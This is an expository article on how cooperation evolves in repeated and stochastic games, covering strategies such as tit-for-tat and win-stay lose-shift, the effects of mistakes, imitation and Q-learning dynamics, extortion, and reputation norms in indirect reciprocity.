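# How cooperation evolves in repeated and stochastic games, and how information about the environment changes it

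## Social dilemmas, changing environments and how strategies spread

In biology and economics, cooperation means giving something up so that someone else gains. Vampire bats share food, which helps them through hungry spells, and herders limit grazing on a common pasture. Such behaviour needs an explanation because an individual who takes the benefits without giving anything up does better, and whatever does better tends to spread through reproduction, imitation or learning. Evolutionary game theory studies the conditions under which cooperation survives anyway. One of its main explanations is direct reciprocity, in which players meet repeatedly and one who helps today may receive help tomorrow. Most models of reciprocity keep the stakes fixed from one meeting to the next, but a pasture that everyone overgrazes is worth less next year. Newer models therefore let behaviour change the environment,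 which raises a question that doesn't arise in fixed games, namely whether populations cooperate more or less when their members know what condition the environment is in.

### The donation game

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The simplest example is the donation game. Two players choose at the same time, each without knowing the other's choice. A player who cooperates pays a cost c and gives the other a benefit b, where b is greater than c. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns:

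| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the co-player does, the player earns 1 more by defecting, because defecting saves the cost of 1. The co-player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 0, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round.

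The donation game is a type of prisoner's dilemma, in which exploiting a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then being exploited. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, note that most models also require two rounds of mutual cooperation to earn a player more than one round as exploiter and one as victim. Here the totals are 4 and 2, so players earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

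For larger groups, the usual model is the public goods game. Each of n players can pay c into a pot, the pot is multiplied by a factor r between 1 and n, and everyone receives an equal share. With four players, c = 1 and r = 1.6, each player gains 0.6 if all contribute. But a contributor gets back only 0.4 of their own payment, so each player does better by keeping the money.

### Repeated games

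In a repeated game, the same players play the same game for many rounds. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't influence what happens in the last, so they have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists avoid this problem by assuming that after each round, another follows with probability δ, the discount factor. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is ten when δ = 0.9. The same mathematics describes players who interact for ever but give next round's payoff only δ times the weight of this round's.

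A player's payoff in the whole game is

(1 − δ) × (payoff in round 1 + δ × payoff in round 2 + δ² × payoff in round 3 + …).

The factor in front turns the sum into an average per round, which can be compared directly with the payoffs in the table above. Two players who always cooperate average 2 each at any δ. A player who gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards averages 3(1 − δ), or 0.3 when δ = 0.9. Many evolutionary models let δ approach 1, so that only the long-run average matters.

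### Stochastic games

A stochastic game is a repeated interaction in which the game played next depends on the present state, the players' actions and possibly chance. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953, and Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, brought it into the study of how cooperation evolves. Their definition has five parts, which a shared pasture can illustrate:

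1. The players: two herders.
2. The states: the pasture is either rich or depleted, and it starts out rich.
3. The actions available in each state: graze lightly (cooperate) or heavily (defect).
4. The transition rule, which gives the chance of each state next round. Here the pasture is rich next round if both herders cooperated, and depleted otherwise.
5. The payoffs: a donation game with c = 1 in both states, but with b = 3 on the rich pasture and b = 1.5 on the depleted one.

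Suppose both herders cooperate in the first round. Each earns 2 and the pasture stays rich. In the second round one of them defects, earning 3 while the other loses 1, and the pasture degrades. If both cooperate in the third round, they earn only 0.5 each, but the pasture recovers for the fourth. Defecting still earns a player more within any single round, whether the pasture is rich or depleted, but it also leaves both players with a worse game in the next round. Hilbe and colleagues found that this kind of feedback can produce high cooperation even when neither state's game would sustain it alone.

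A transition vector summarizes the rule by listing the probability that the next state is the better one. The first three entries apply when the current state is the better one and two, one or no players cooperate. The last three cover the same cases in the worse state. The pasture's vector is (1, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0). If a depleted pasture recovered only one time in five after both herders cooperated, the vector would be (1, 0, 0; 0.2, 0, 0). Theorists call the game stochastic even when every entry is 0 or 1 and the transitions involve no chance. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

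The framework does not fix the length of a round. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that a round might be a year for a pasture, and that the modeller should choose a discount factor to match.

### Strategies with a memory of one round

A strategy for a repeated game must specify an action after every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Most of this literature therefore studies memory-one strategies, in which a player's action depends only on the last round's actions and, if it is known, the present state. This restriction is also somewhat realistic. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, point to experiments in which people had trouble recalling what their co-players had done, especially when they had several co-players.

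Without state information, such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. The table lists the player's own last action first and the co-player's second, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
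| Always defect (ALLD) | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GRIM | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A TFT player copies the co-player's last action and can ignore their own. Strategies that ignore the player's own last action are called reactive, and ALLC and ALLD are trivial examples. GRIM and WSLS require a player to remember both actions. A GRIM player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Remembering the last round is enough for this, because the outcome CC cannot recur once a GRIM player has started to defect. WSLS differs from GRIM only in the last entry, which determines whether two players who are both defecting can return to cooperation.

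Entries may also lie between 0 and 1, as in a generous version of TFT that sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. If the players know which of two states they are in, a strategy needs four entries for each state. That raises the number of strategies with only zeros and ones from 16 to 256.

Once both players have a strategy, the outcome of one round fixes the probabilities of the next, so the game forms a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on the present one. The long-run frequency of each outcome determines the players' average payoffs. A WSLS player facing ALLD, for example, alternates forever between defecting and cooperating, because it switches after mutual defection and again after being exploited. The WSLS player averages −0.5 per round and the defector 1.5. A TFT player facing ALLD loses 1 in the first round and nothing after it. Modellers usually add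 a small probability that a player does the opposite of what they intended, 1 in 100 in Baek and colleagues' calculations. This is realistic, and it also makes the long-run frequencies independent of the opening moves.

Conditional strategies contain threats that a player may prefer not to carry out. In *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, Weisstein defines a subgame perfect equilibrium as a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach if they follow their strategies. If one of two TFT players defects once, TFT has them take turns defecting from then on, and each averages 1 per round. The player due to retaliate could cooperate instead and return both to 2 per round. With b = 3 and c = 1, this gives that player a higher total payoff whenever δ is above 1/3. So for patient players who make no mistakes, TFT against TFT is a Nash equilibrium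 but not a subgame perfect one.

### Spreading by imitation

An equilibrium is a point at which players might stay. How a population gets there, if it does, depends on how its members change their strategies, and the most common assumption is that they copy each other. In the version that Hilbe and colleagues use, a population of fixed size, typically 100, plays the game, everyone against everyone. Then chance picks a learner and a role model. The learner adopts the role model's strategy with probability

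1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the role model's payoff minus the learner's and β is the selection strength.

In a population of one ALLD player and 99 ALLC players, with b = 3 and c = 1, the defector averages 3 per round and each cooperator about 1.97. A cooperator who compares payoffs with the defector switches to defection with probability 0.74 at β = 1. The probability is 0.503 at β = 0.01, where selection is weak and payoffs barely affect who copies whom, and almost 1 at β = 10, where selection is strong. Defection has the advantage in each case, and once it has taken over, everyone's payoff has fallen from about 2 to 0. Imitation favours strategies that earn more than others in the population, but their spread need not raise the population's average payoff.

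If learners only copied others, everybody would soon have the same strategy. The models therefore include random exploration, or mutation, in which a learner has a small probability of picking a strategy at random instead of copying a role model. If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next one appears. Researchers can then calculate exactly how much of the time the population spends with each strategy, and from that its long-run cooperation rate. Assuming weak selection also often allows exact formulas, but it describes populations in which a strategy's success hardly affects whether others copy it.

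The convenient assumptions of a small population and rare mutations can affect how much cooperation evolves in a model. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated memory-one players under different population sizes and mutation rates. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, payoffs stayed low in many donation games. With 1,000 players and a rate of 1 in 100, the population reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried. Low cooperation in a small population with rare mutations may therefore be due as much to those assumptions as to reciprocity itself.

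Cooperation also depends on which payoffs imitators compare. Under the standard rule, they compare accurate averages over all their interactions. In the simulations of *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023), less cooperation evolved when players remembered only some of their payoffs.

### Learning from one's own rewards

The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an agent never looks at anyone else's payoff and adjusts to its own. The usual method here is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation s it can observe and a column for each action a, and each entry Q(s, a) is a running estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action there. After each round it corrects one entry:

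Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [reward + δ × (highest Q in the next situation) − Q(s, a)].

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent just experienced and what it expected. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) set α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9 in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*. If every entry in the table starts at zero, an agent that cooperates with a defector and receives a reward of −1 lowers the entry for that choice to −0.1.

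After this small change, an agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate will defect in that situation, because its estimate for defection is still 0. It may then never find out that its co-player would have cooperated in return if the agent had tried cooperating again. Agents therefore need to explore by sometimes ignoring their tables and acting at random, which they do with probability 1 in 100 in Ku and colleagues' simulations.

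An imitator copies a complete strategy that has already worked for someone else, whereas a Q-learner builds its strategy entry by entry as it plays. The two processes can produce different outcomes. In imitation models of networks where a few individuals have very many neighbours, cooperation typically depends on these hubs. Ku and colleagues found that hubs using Q-learning hardly cooperated.

### What a player can know

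A strategy can depend on any one of three things: the state of the environment, the co-player's last action or the co-player's reputation. A herder deciding how heavily to graze, for example, might look at the grass, remember what the neighbour did last year, or ask others about the neighbour's character. Hilbe and colleagues describe a strategy that cooperates only in the better state, regardless of what anyone has done. TFT uses only the co-player's last action. Reputation works between strangers because it is based on third parties' judgements, but it requires a shared rule for deciding which actions earn a good or bad reputation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, modelled Q-learners with each kind of knowledge separately and found conditions under which each could sustain cooperation.

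Researchers use "information" for all of this, and sometimes for more. Ku and colleagues, for example, study how much information is best for cooperation by varying the number of neighbours whose actions an agent sees. This does not affect whether the agent knows the state of the environment.

Remembering past actions can also reveal the current state. On the pasture described above, anyone who remembers what both herders did last round already knows whether the grass is rich. More generally, Hilbe and colleagues proved that if the players' actions alone determine the next state with certainty, every memory-one strategy that uses the state has an equivalent that ignores it and earns the same payoff. State information can make a difference only where chance or the present state also influences the next state. It can then raise or lower cooperation, and some populations cooperate more without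 it.

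## Cooperation between the same players in a fixed game, and what mistakes do to it

### When reciprocity pays

Suppose a player meets a GRIM player. Cooperating throughout earns b − c in every round. Defecting earns b once, which is c more than cooperating would have earned. After that, though, the GRIM player defects for ever, and the best the other can do is to keep defecting and earn 0. A single gain of c therefore costs b − c in every later round. With discounting, these losses add up to (b − c) × δ/(1 − δ), and cooperation pays if this sum is at least c. The condition simplifies to

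δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be at least 1/3, or an expected 1.5 rounds. At δ = 0.9, a defector gains 1 and loses 18.

The threshold is the same for TFT. A player who defects once against TFT and then goes back to cooperating gains c from the defection. In the next round the TFT player retaliates, and the first player earns −c instead of b − c, a loss of b. Because this loss comes one round later, defecting doesn't pay if δb ≥ c.

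Under WSLS the punishment lasts only one round. If one of two WSLS players defects, their actions differ, so both defect in the next round. Their actions then match, so both cooperate again. The defector has gained c and lost b − c one round later, and cooperation holds if

δ(b − c) ≥ c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, this requires δ ≥ 1/2. As δ approaches 1, the condition becomes b ≥ 2c, and in a game that fails it no amount of patience helps. Take b = 1.5 and c = 1. A player who always defects against WSLS earns 1.5 in every other round, an average of 0.75, whereas mutual cooperation pays 0.5. GRIM players could still sustain cooperation in that game once δ reached 2/3. (The limit b ≥ 2c applies to a fixed game and shifts when defection also damages the environment.)

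### Too many equilibria

The same kind of threat can sustain many other arrangements. Suppose one player cooperates in every round and the other only in every second round, and each will defect forever if the other departs from this schedule. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first player averages 0.5 per round and the second 2.5. This is unfair, but a patient first player has no reason to deviate, because the mutual defection that follows would yield 0 per round. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at any δ.

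García and van Veelen (2018) explain the more general result, known as the folk theorem, in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If δ is large enough, an equilibrium exists for every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least what they would get from mutual defection. Rossetti and Hilbe add that the required δ may be too high to occur in practice.

The theorem is about what can persist. A population of ALLD players is in equilibrium because a lone cooperator meets only defectors, and a population of GRIM players is in equilibrium because a lone defector does worse than the rest. Which equilibrium a population reaches depends on where it starts, which new strategies appear, and chance. It also depends on mistakes, because some strategies that sustain full cooperation in their absence cannot restore it after a single one.

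### One slip

Rossetti and Hilbe distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of action, also called a trembling hand, a player means to cooperate but defects. Both players know what happened, even if the co-player can't tell whether it was deliberate. In an error of perception, a player misreads or misremembers what the co-player did, so the two have different beliefs about the last round.

The table shows play between two players with the same strategy. Player A makes an error of action in round 2, and neither player makes another mistake. A's action comes first in each pair.

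| Both players use | Round 1 | Round 2 (A slips) | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| GRIM | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| WSLS | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC |

As in the earlier example, the TFT players take turns defecting, and with b = 3 and c = 1 each averages 1 per round instead of 2. The GRIM players never cooperate again. The WSLS players both defect for one round and then return to cooperating. In the WSLS case, A earns 3 and then 0 over rounds 2 and 3, compared with 4 from two rounds of cooperation, so A has no reason to defect on purpose. B earns −1 and then 0, and so bears most of the loss.

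Errors of perception have much the same effect, but with a delay. If A wrongly believes that B defected in round 2, A defects in response in round 3, while B, who noticed nothing unusual, cooperates. From there each pair goes through the sequence in the table. The difference is that A considers its defection a fair reply, while B sees it as unprovoked.

### Long-run payoffs

Over a long game players make many mistakes, and the second may undo or worsen the first. Modellers average over all of them with the Markov chain described earlier, whose states are the four outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD. Let ε be the probability of an error of action. Two TFT players who have just both cooperated both intend to cooperate again, and they succeed with probability (1 − ε)². With ε = 0.01, the probabilities of moving from each outcome (rows) to the next (columns) are:

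| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| CD | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| DC | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| DD | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

The long-run frequencies of the outcomes are the four numbers that stay the same when multiplied by this matrix. Here each column adds up to 1, as each row does, and in that case the four frequencies are equal. Each outcome occurs a quarter of the time, so the players cooperate in half of all rounds and average

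(2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1.

The 50% cooperation rate doesn't depend on how rare mistakes are. A TFT player copies the co-player's last action, with a probability ε of making an error. If each player cooperates with probability x in one round, the probability for the next round is (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x). This probability stays the same from round to round only at x = 1/2, because errors turn C into D as easily as D into C. Rarer mistakes only slow the decline. At ε = 0.01, if two TFT players start out cooperating, their cooperation rate falls to about 75% after 34 rounds.

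The same calculation gives a cooperation rate of about 97% for two WSLS players and 1.5% for two GRIM players. Baek and colleagues call WSLS a self-cooperator and GRIM a self-defector, although the two rules differ only in what a player does after mutual defection. GRIM is the stronger deterrent if nobody makes mistakes, since it needs only δ ≥ c/b to sustain cooperation. When mistakes happen, two GRIM players spend nearly all their time punishing each other by defecting.

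This has a large effect on which strategies evolve. Baek and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who could use any of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and made mistakes 1% of the time. When the cost was 20% of the benefit, WSLS was the most common strategy, with a long-run share of 26%, against 11% for ALLD. When the cost was 60% of the benefit, which violates the condition b ≥ 2c, WSLS dropped to 8% and ALLD rose to 27%. When selection was strong and the cost was low, WSLS could reach almost 100%.

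### How much to forgive

TFT pairs would recover if they sometimes cooperated after a defection. A player using Generous TFT always cooperates after the co-player cooperated, and cooperates with probability g after the co-player defected. With ε = 0.01, two such players cooperate about 92% of the time at g = 0.1, compared with 50% at g = 0.

Too much generosity invites exploitation, and there is an exact limit. By cooperating now, a player who faces generous TFT raises the co-player's chance of cooperating next round from g to 1. For a very patient player this is worth (1 − g)b, and it costs c. Cooperating is therefore worth its cost as long as

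g ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, players can forgive up to two defections in three (g = 2/3). Two players who forgive this often cooperate about 98.5% of the time at ε = 0.01, slightly more than WSLS players do. Against them, a player who always defects earns 3 × 2/3 = 2 per round, the same as a player who always cooperates. If g were any higher, always defecting would earn more.

The limit on generosity also depends on which payoffs imitators compare. Nowak reports that in the model with limited payoff memory described earlier, generosity can't exceed 1/2 when players look only at the payoff from their last interaction, however large the benefit of cooperation.

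### Tournaments and extortion

Before researchers simulated evolving populations on a large scale, they compared strategies in tournaments. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited other scientists to submit strategies as computer programs, and had every program play every other for 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat (TFT) won. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* lists four principles behind its success: avoid envy, be nice (never defect first), reciprocate, and keep it simple. "Avoid envy" fits because TFT can never earn more than its co-player in a match. It won the tournament because it cooperated profitably with many of the other entrants.

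The result is also limited because a different set of entrants might have produced a different winner. Rossetti and Hilbe note that TFT's success depends on which strategies take part and how often players make mistakes. WSLS often does better than TFT in an evolving population, where successful strategies become more common and mutation adds new ones. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported this unexpected result in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*.

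How well a strategy does against individual opponents can differ even more from how well it does in a population. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a memory-one player can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the co-player does. Generous TFT at its limit of 1 − c/b is one example, since it fixes the co-player's payoff at b − c. Another is an extortionate strategy, which guarantees its user a fixed multiple of the co-player's gain over mutual defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player can enforce a factor of two by cooperating with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperated and never after the co-player defected. The co-player then does best by always cooperating, earning 1.14 per round while the extortioner earns 2.29.

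This works only as long as extortioners are rare. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) point out in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that a successful strategy spreads and so meets itself more often, and two extortioners hold each other to a payoff of 0. In their simulations with all memory-one strategies, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations, of up to about ten players, where earning more than the others matters more than earning a lot. In larger populations, extortion was at most a transitional stage. Extortioners do as well as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can spread there by chance, and WSLS players can then replace them.

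But extortion can succeed if the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, because extortioners then needn't meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that the population that evolves more slowly can come to extort the faster one, and in one simulation the hosts obtained more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. People resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, extortioners beat each of their human opponents but earned less than generous players did.

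### Why no strategy is safe for ever

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, any rare mutant does worse. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no strategy without randomization meets this standard.

In a population of TFT players who make no mistakes, an ALLC player cooperates in every round, as the others do, and earns the same payoff. ALLC is therefore a neutral mutant, meaning that selection neither favors nor opposes it and its share changes only by chance. In a population of 100, a single neutral mutant has a 1% chance of eventually taking over.

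Defectors still fail while ALLC is rare. In a long game, an ALLD player earns about 3 per round from each ALLC player and about 0 from each TFT player, while ALLC and TFT players earn about 2 from each other. But if ALLC drifts above two thirds of the population, ALLD earns more than 2 and spreads. This threshold is again 1 − c/b, because a defector earns the same on average whether two thirds of the players always forgive or a single opponent forgives two thirds of the time.

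García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that this can happen to any equilibrium, not just TFT, if δ is large enough. A neutral mutant can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage, a sequence they call an indirect invasion. This includes equilibria in which everyone defects. For example, Suspicious TFT defects in the first round and then copies the co-player. Among ALLD players it always defects, so it can drift in. Once it is common, a mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the co-player can spread. The mutant's cooperation in round 1 leads Suspicious TFT to cooperate in round 2, and both cooperate from then on.

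Populations should therefore move back and forth between cooperation and defection, and in simulations they do. García and van Veelen (2018) ran simulations with no limit on how complicated a strategy could become. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the transitions between equilibria in populations of more than 500 players, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. They conclude that cleverer strategies can't end the cycles, and that the way new strategies arise matters more for how much players cooperate.

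When players make mistakes, strategies that behave identically in an error-free game no longer do so. ALLC has an advantage among TFT players who sometimes slip, because an ALLC player never gets drawn into a cycle of retaliation. Baek and colleagues found that populations restricted to the simplest deterministic rules, which respond only to the co-player's last action, tend to cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. The step from ALLD to TFT is the hardest, because at least two TFT players must be present before TFT has an advantage over ALLD, whereas a single ALLC player has an advantage among TFT players and a single ALLD player has one among ALLC players. When the cost of cooperation was 60% of the benefit, the population spent 62% of the time in ALLD, 27% in TFT and only 4% in ALLC.

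ALLC can't drift into a WSLS population. If a WSLS player defects by mistake against an ALLC player, it gets a high payoff and so keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. In a long game with rare mistakes, the ALLC player therefore averages about 0.5 per round, while WSLS players earn almost 2 from each other. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) shows more generally that if mistakes are always possible, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable provided that it is the best response to itself after every possible history. ALLD satisfies this condition, and so does WSLS when δ(b − c) > c.

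Even this protection is incomplete in a finite population. Baek and colleagues found less cooperation at low costs when players could use any probabilities between 0 and 1 than when they could use only fixed responses. With so many strategies available, some mutants are almost identical to WSLS and do only slightly worse. These mutants can spread by chance, and ALLD can invade some of them more easily than it can invade WSLS.

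How much cooperation is lost to this process depends strongly on population size and mutation. In Nowak's simulations, cooperation typically collapsed because reciprocators had drifted towards too much leniency. Frequent mutation shortened the periods of defection because TFT-like strategies, which can invade ALLD, appeared sooner. It also shortened the periods of cooperation in populations of 100, but in populations of 500 or 1,000 those periods lasted at least as long as before, because mutation maintained a mixture of strategies that slowed the drift towards ALLC. With 1,000 players, very strong selection and mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%, the population was cooperative nearly all the time. At higher rates, mutation overwhelmed selection.

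In the most favourable conditions, cooperation remained high even when its cost was 99.7% of the benefit. So cooperation can last even though no particular strategy does, because one cooperative strategy may replace another. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) had already shown in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that more mutation can help, though they studied populations of at most 200. Nowak's result also depends on the assumption that mutants often have probabilities of cooperating very close to 0 or 1. When he drew the probabilities uniformly instead, evolution reached the maximum payoff in far fewer games.

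### Remembering more than one round

A longer memory makes new punishments possible. Suppose players respond to a defection with k rounds of mutual defection and then return to cooperation. For very patient players, deviating doesn't pay if

k(b − c) ≥ c.

WSLS is the case k = 1. It fails when b = 1.5 and c = 1, but two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain cooperation there. When b = 1.2, five rounds are needed. This matches an equilibrium analysis that Nowak cites, in which the strategy needs to remember five rounds. Players can thus sustain cooperation at a low benefit without GRIM's endless punishment.

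A player with only one round of memory can approximate this by randomizing. In the game with b = 1.5, ALLD gains nothing against a variant of WSLS that returns to cooperation with probability 1/2 after mutual defection. The average punishment is two rounds long. But when two players both use this variant, they have to return to cooperation in the same round. If only one does, both defect in the next round and have to try again. Once a mistake has led them into mutual defection, they need six rounds on average to get back to cooperation, whereas ordinary WSLS players need one.

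Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, worked out how forgiving players can be if they remember the co-player's last n actions. They proved that it's enough to test a strategy against opponents who follow a fixed rule based on their own last n actions, rather than against every possible way of exploiting it, because the player being exploited responds only to those actions. For n = 2, there are 16 such rules.

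For players who only count defections, the result is a simple generalization of generous TFT. Each defection among the n remembered actions must lower the probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb). With b = 3, c = 1 and n = 3, a player may cooperate with probability at most 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three. Some reasonable-sounding rules, such as tit-for-two-tats, are too lenient. A tit-for-two-tats player defects only after two defections in a row, so an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers a defection and averages 2.5 per round, instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation.

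Glynatsi and colleagues simulated evolution among players who remembered one, two or three rounds. Longer memory clearly raised the cooperation rate when players could respond to the order of the co-player's actions, but made almost no difference when they could only count them. Counting strategies can sustain full cooperation just as well once they are established, but they are less likely to evolve in the first place.

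Other recent work mostly suggests that longer memory helps cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) measures how much a strategy contributes to cooperation in the whole population, and finds that strategies with long memories contribute more. Exact results remain hard to obtain because the number of deterministic strategies grows so fast, from 16 with one round of memory to 65,536 with two. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe, 2024) derives some for evolution in small steps, including a proof that, for any length of memory, every path a population can take through the strategies has a counterpart that runs backwards in time.

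Nowak's simulations suggest that the value of a second round of memory depends on the game and on whether players can randomize. When they could, one round was enough in his prisoner's dilemmas with large populations and frequent mutation. A second round helped in many snowdrift games, where a player's best action is the opposite of the co-player's and the two often earn most by taking turns. It also helped players who could not randomize and responded in a fixed way apart from rare mistakes. With one round of memory, these players reached the maximum payoff in only some of the easier games and in no prisoner's dilemma, but with two rounds they reached it in every game.

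## Cooperation through reputation, and what happens when observers disagree

Direct reciprocity requires the same two players to meet again, but people also help strangers they may never meet again. Indirect reciprocity explains this through reputation. A donor who helps gains a good reputation among those who see or hear about it, and someone who has never met the donor may later help them because of it. In the standard model, each round randomly pairs two members of a large population, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor either gives up c so that the recipient gains b, or refuses and loses nothing.

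A social norm is a rule for updating a donor's reputation based on the donor's action and, often, the current reputations of the donor and the recipient. In most models, a reputation is either good or bad. A strategy determines whom a donor helps. Discriminators, the conditional cooperators of this literature, help recipients with good reputations and refuse to help those with bad ones.

### Image scoring

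Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest norm, image scoring, in 1998. Under this norm, observers consider only the action, so a donor who helps gets a good reputation and a donor who refuses gets a bad one.

Suppose donors know a recipient's reputation with probability q, and give recipients they know nothing about the benefit of the doubt. In a population of discriminators in good standing, a player who always helps receives b in each turn as recipient and pays c in each turn as donor, which makes b − c for one turn in each role. A player who never helps pays nothing, but receives b only from donors who don't know their reputation, an average of (1 − q)b. Helping pays if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

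q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know more than a third of reputations for helping to earn more than refusing. Helping earns 2, while refusing earns 1.5 at q = 0.5 and 2.4 at q = 0.2. The condition has the same form as δ ≥ c/b for direct reciprocity, because q is the chance that an action affects how the next partner behaves. For agents that learn from their own rewards, Geng and colleagues derive the condition δq > c/b.

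The calculation compares players who help everyone with players who help no one, but leaves out what happens when a discriminator meets a defector. Suppose Ann refuses to help Ben, who has never helped anybody. Observers see her refuse and give her a bad reputation. Carl then refuses to help Ann because of her reputation, and gets a bad reputation himself. Unconditional cooperators never run this risk, so they do better than discriminators and spread. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the scoring dilemma.

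Even without any defectors, a few mistakes are enough to cause it. Suppose 2% of intended help fails and observers misjudge 2% of actions, the error rates that Michel-Mata and colleagues use. If a share g of the discriminators is good, a donor helps with probability 0.98g, and the share in good standing settles where

g = 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.98g.

The solution is g = 0.34. Two thirds of the population are in bad standing although nobody set out to exploit anyone.

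### The leading eight

Observers can avoid this problem if they also consider whom the donor refused. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 256 norms that judge a donor by the donor's action and both players' reputations. They paired each norm with each of the 16 strategies for deciding whether to help based on the two reputations. Only eight of the 4,096 combinations, known as the leading eight, both produced high cooperation and resisted invasion by every other strategy.

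All eight norms agree on the basic cases. A donor becomes good by helping a good recipient and bad by refusing one. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good, whereas image scoring would make that donor bad. Donors always help good recipients, and good donors always refuse bad ones. The table shows where the eight differ, based on the full list in Schmid (2021), *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*. The middle columns give the donor's new reputation.

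| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | What a bad donor should do with a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | help |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | bad | good | bad | help |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | good | good | refuse |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuse |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuse |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | bad | good | refuse |
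| L7 (Staying) | good | bad | bad | refuse |
| L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | bad | refuse |

In the same example under Consistent Standing, Ben is bad because he refused a good recipient. Ann, who is good, refuses to help him and stays good, so Carl helps her when they meet. If Ann had helped Ben, she would have become bad. Ben can become good again by helping the next person he meets, whether that person is good or bad. His refusal saved him c = 1, but if he is a recipient before he has recovered, he loses b = 3. Discriminators can therefore punish defectors without setting off a chain of refusals, and unconditional cooperators lose their advantage.

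*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) derives the leading eight again as part of a complete description of the stable norms when everyone agrees on each person's reputation, so the list doesn't depend on the details of one search. The paper also extends this description to several types of error and to costly punishment.

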